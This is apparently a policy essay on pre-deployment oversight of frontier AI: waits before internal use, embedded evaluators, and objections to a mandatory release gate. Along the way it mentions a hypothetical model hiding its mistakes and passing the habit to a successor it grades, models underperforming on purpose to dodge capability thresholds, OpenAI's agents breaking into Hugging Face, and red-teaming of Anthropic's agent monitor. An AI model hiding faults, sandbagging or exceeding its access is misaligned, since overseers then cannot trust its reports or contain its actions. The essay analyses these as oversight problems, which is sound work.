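A rule that applies only at public release may come too late to prevent some of the harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that, before release, a model can be misused or behave dangerously inside the company that built it, and its weights can be stolen. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier and forecasting them before training begins.

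AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delaying a model's public release might make things worse unless the developer also delays development and internal use. One reason is that the company could use the unreleased model to build a stronger successor while customers and most outside researchers still had only the older one. By the time reviewers cleared the first model, the company might depend on a successor that nobody outside had tested.

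In November 2026, Wang proposed a minimum wait before internal use. A fixed wait has an advantage over a review with a deadline, because it ends on the same day whether or not the government has enough staff. If every developer had to wait equally long, each would also gain less by rushing than in the two-developer game. But a developer could leave the model idle for two weeks and then start using it untested, so the rule would also have to give evaluators access during the wait.

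Anthropic has been trying a narrower version, in which it waits two weeks before using a model to train its successors. That is a substantial delay, about a fifth of the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it would also make a test much more likely to detect rare behaviour. If Heron's evaluator spent three days on set-up and then ran 60 tests a day for the remaining eleven, it would complete 660 runs. Its chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would be about 0.1%, compared with 30% when it has only two days of runs. It would still have a 52% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

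This timing makes sense because faults can spread from one model to the next. Developers use models to write training examples and code, and to grade answers. If Heron learned to hide its mistakes and then graded its successor's work, the successor might learn the same habit. Finding the fault in Heron a month later wouldn't remove it from a successor that had already been trained.

Both kinds of wait are hard to enforce from outside a company. A launch is public, but only insiders know when an engineer first gives a new model a real task. A rule would also have to distinguish testing from use, since a developer could call a week of ordinary programming an evaluation. Checking this would require regular access to the company's records.

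### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could have that access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for independent assessors who work in a developer's offices and have much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That assessment was harder because the investigators couldn't question the model involved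 or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

Embedded evaluators could reduce postponement because they would have signed the confidentiality terms and learned the company's software before a model was ready, and could test checkpoints during training. If this saved Heron's evaluator the three days of set-up, its chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time would fall from 30% to 5%. A late checkpoint would also disrupt the evaluation less, since the evaluator would have studied earlier ones.

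Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body and, as the practice matured, to the government. The company would have to publish a plan stating which recommendations it would follow.

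None of this lets the evaluator delay a launch, and a quarterly report could come out two months after the launch. The arrangement is also still voluntary. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but they could end or narrow the arrangement, just as they have changed other policies. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right of access, on request, to the biggest developers' systems, staff and unredacted records.

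Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would sacrifice some of the familiarity that saves time. Developers worry that evaluators will see trade secrets unrelated to the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. These precautions are reasonable, though a company could use close supervision to discourage its own staff from speaking freely.

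### Arguments against a mandatory gate

Many of the tests that a binding rule would depend on are immature. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), and she considers the methods for cyber and biological risks unsettled too. An unreliable test does little harm in a system card, where readers can discount it, but it does more if it decides whether a company may sell its product.

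Suppose that 3 of the 60 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. On average it will flag 2.4 dangerous models and 5.7 safe ones, so about 70% of the flagged models will be safe. This is a good argument against permanently refusing release because of a single result, but a weaker one against a short hold, during which reviewers could repeat the test and clear most of the false alarms. The American AI Security Act also calls for developers to carry out recommendations, such as tightening a filter, which are easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a ban. Reviewers with a legal right to test every important model would also learn faster which tests work.

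In the same example, the test misses 0.6 dangerous models on average. Government clearance could then give false assurance, because customers might trust a cleared model more. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that some dangerous abilities may appear only once people use a system in complex real conditions, and that regulation should begin before development. The worry about false assurance is realistic, since testers missed the weakness in Fable 5. But a model can have undiscovered faults whether or not the government has reviewed it. Officials could limit misplaced trust by publishing what they tested and what they left out, and Congress could specify that clearance doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. The government would also need the power to act after release, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

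A government that can hold back a model for safety reasons can also do it to punish a company or favour its rival. This is probably the most serious objection to a binding rule, given that the White House has stopped CAISI's reports and the Defense Department has used purchasing to punish Anthropic. Anthropic's draft tries to limit the danger by requiring a judge to agree before the government can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence at a hearing and send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

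However, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A developer earning $5 million a day could lose as much as $225 million in 45 days without ever getting an ordinary court hearing. But the government already has broad powers, as the June order against Fable 5 showed. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could leave companies better protected than they are now.

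Opponents also argue that a gate would slow American companies while foreign ones kept going. Trump gave a similar reason for withdrawing his May order. If the leading American developers are only a few months apart, a month's delay for one could change their ranking, but a rule that delayed them all equally wouldn't. A foreign rival not covered by the rule would gain up to a month on each release, or up to two with the extension. Congress could reduce this advantage by applying the same rule to foreign models sold in the United States, as the EU does in its own market.

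A gate is harder to enforce for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An American could download one from a foreign website whatever Congress decided. A second bill from Gottheimer, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from federal devices but wouldn't affect private users. A gate therefore can't keep every dangerous model out of the country. It could still be worth having for the models it covers, especially American open-weight ones, because a developer can't withdraw those after release or, as Khan notes, observe what people do with them. The case for delaying an American model weakens once an equally dangerous foreign one is freely available.

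Finally, developers could arrange their work to stay outside the rule. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could stop just short of that, or find a more efficient method that reaches the same ability with less computing. The bill requires officials to consider such efficiency gains when they review the threshold, but it lets them only raise it, and more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Congress could fix this by letting officials lower the threshold too. A threshold based on what a model can do is harder to avoid through efficient training, but someone has to test the model to know whether it applies, and a model may underperform on purpose. Officials could combine the two by requiring a short capability test for any model that came close to the computing threshold.

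A company could also divide a large improvement into several updates, each too small to count as a substantial modification. If each update made Heron 5% better at network intrusion and only a 20% gain triggered a review, the company could release any number of updates without a review. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one they fully tested. The fourth update would then bring the total gain to about 22% and trigger a review.
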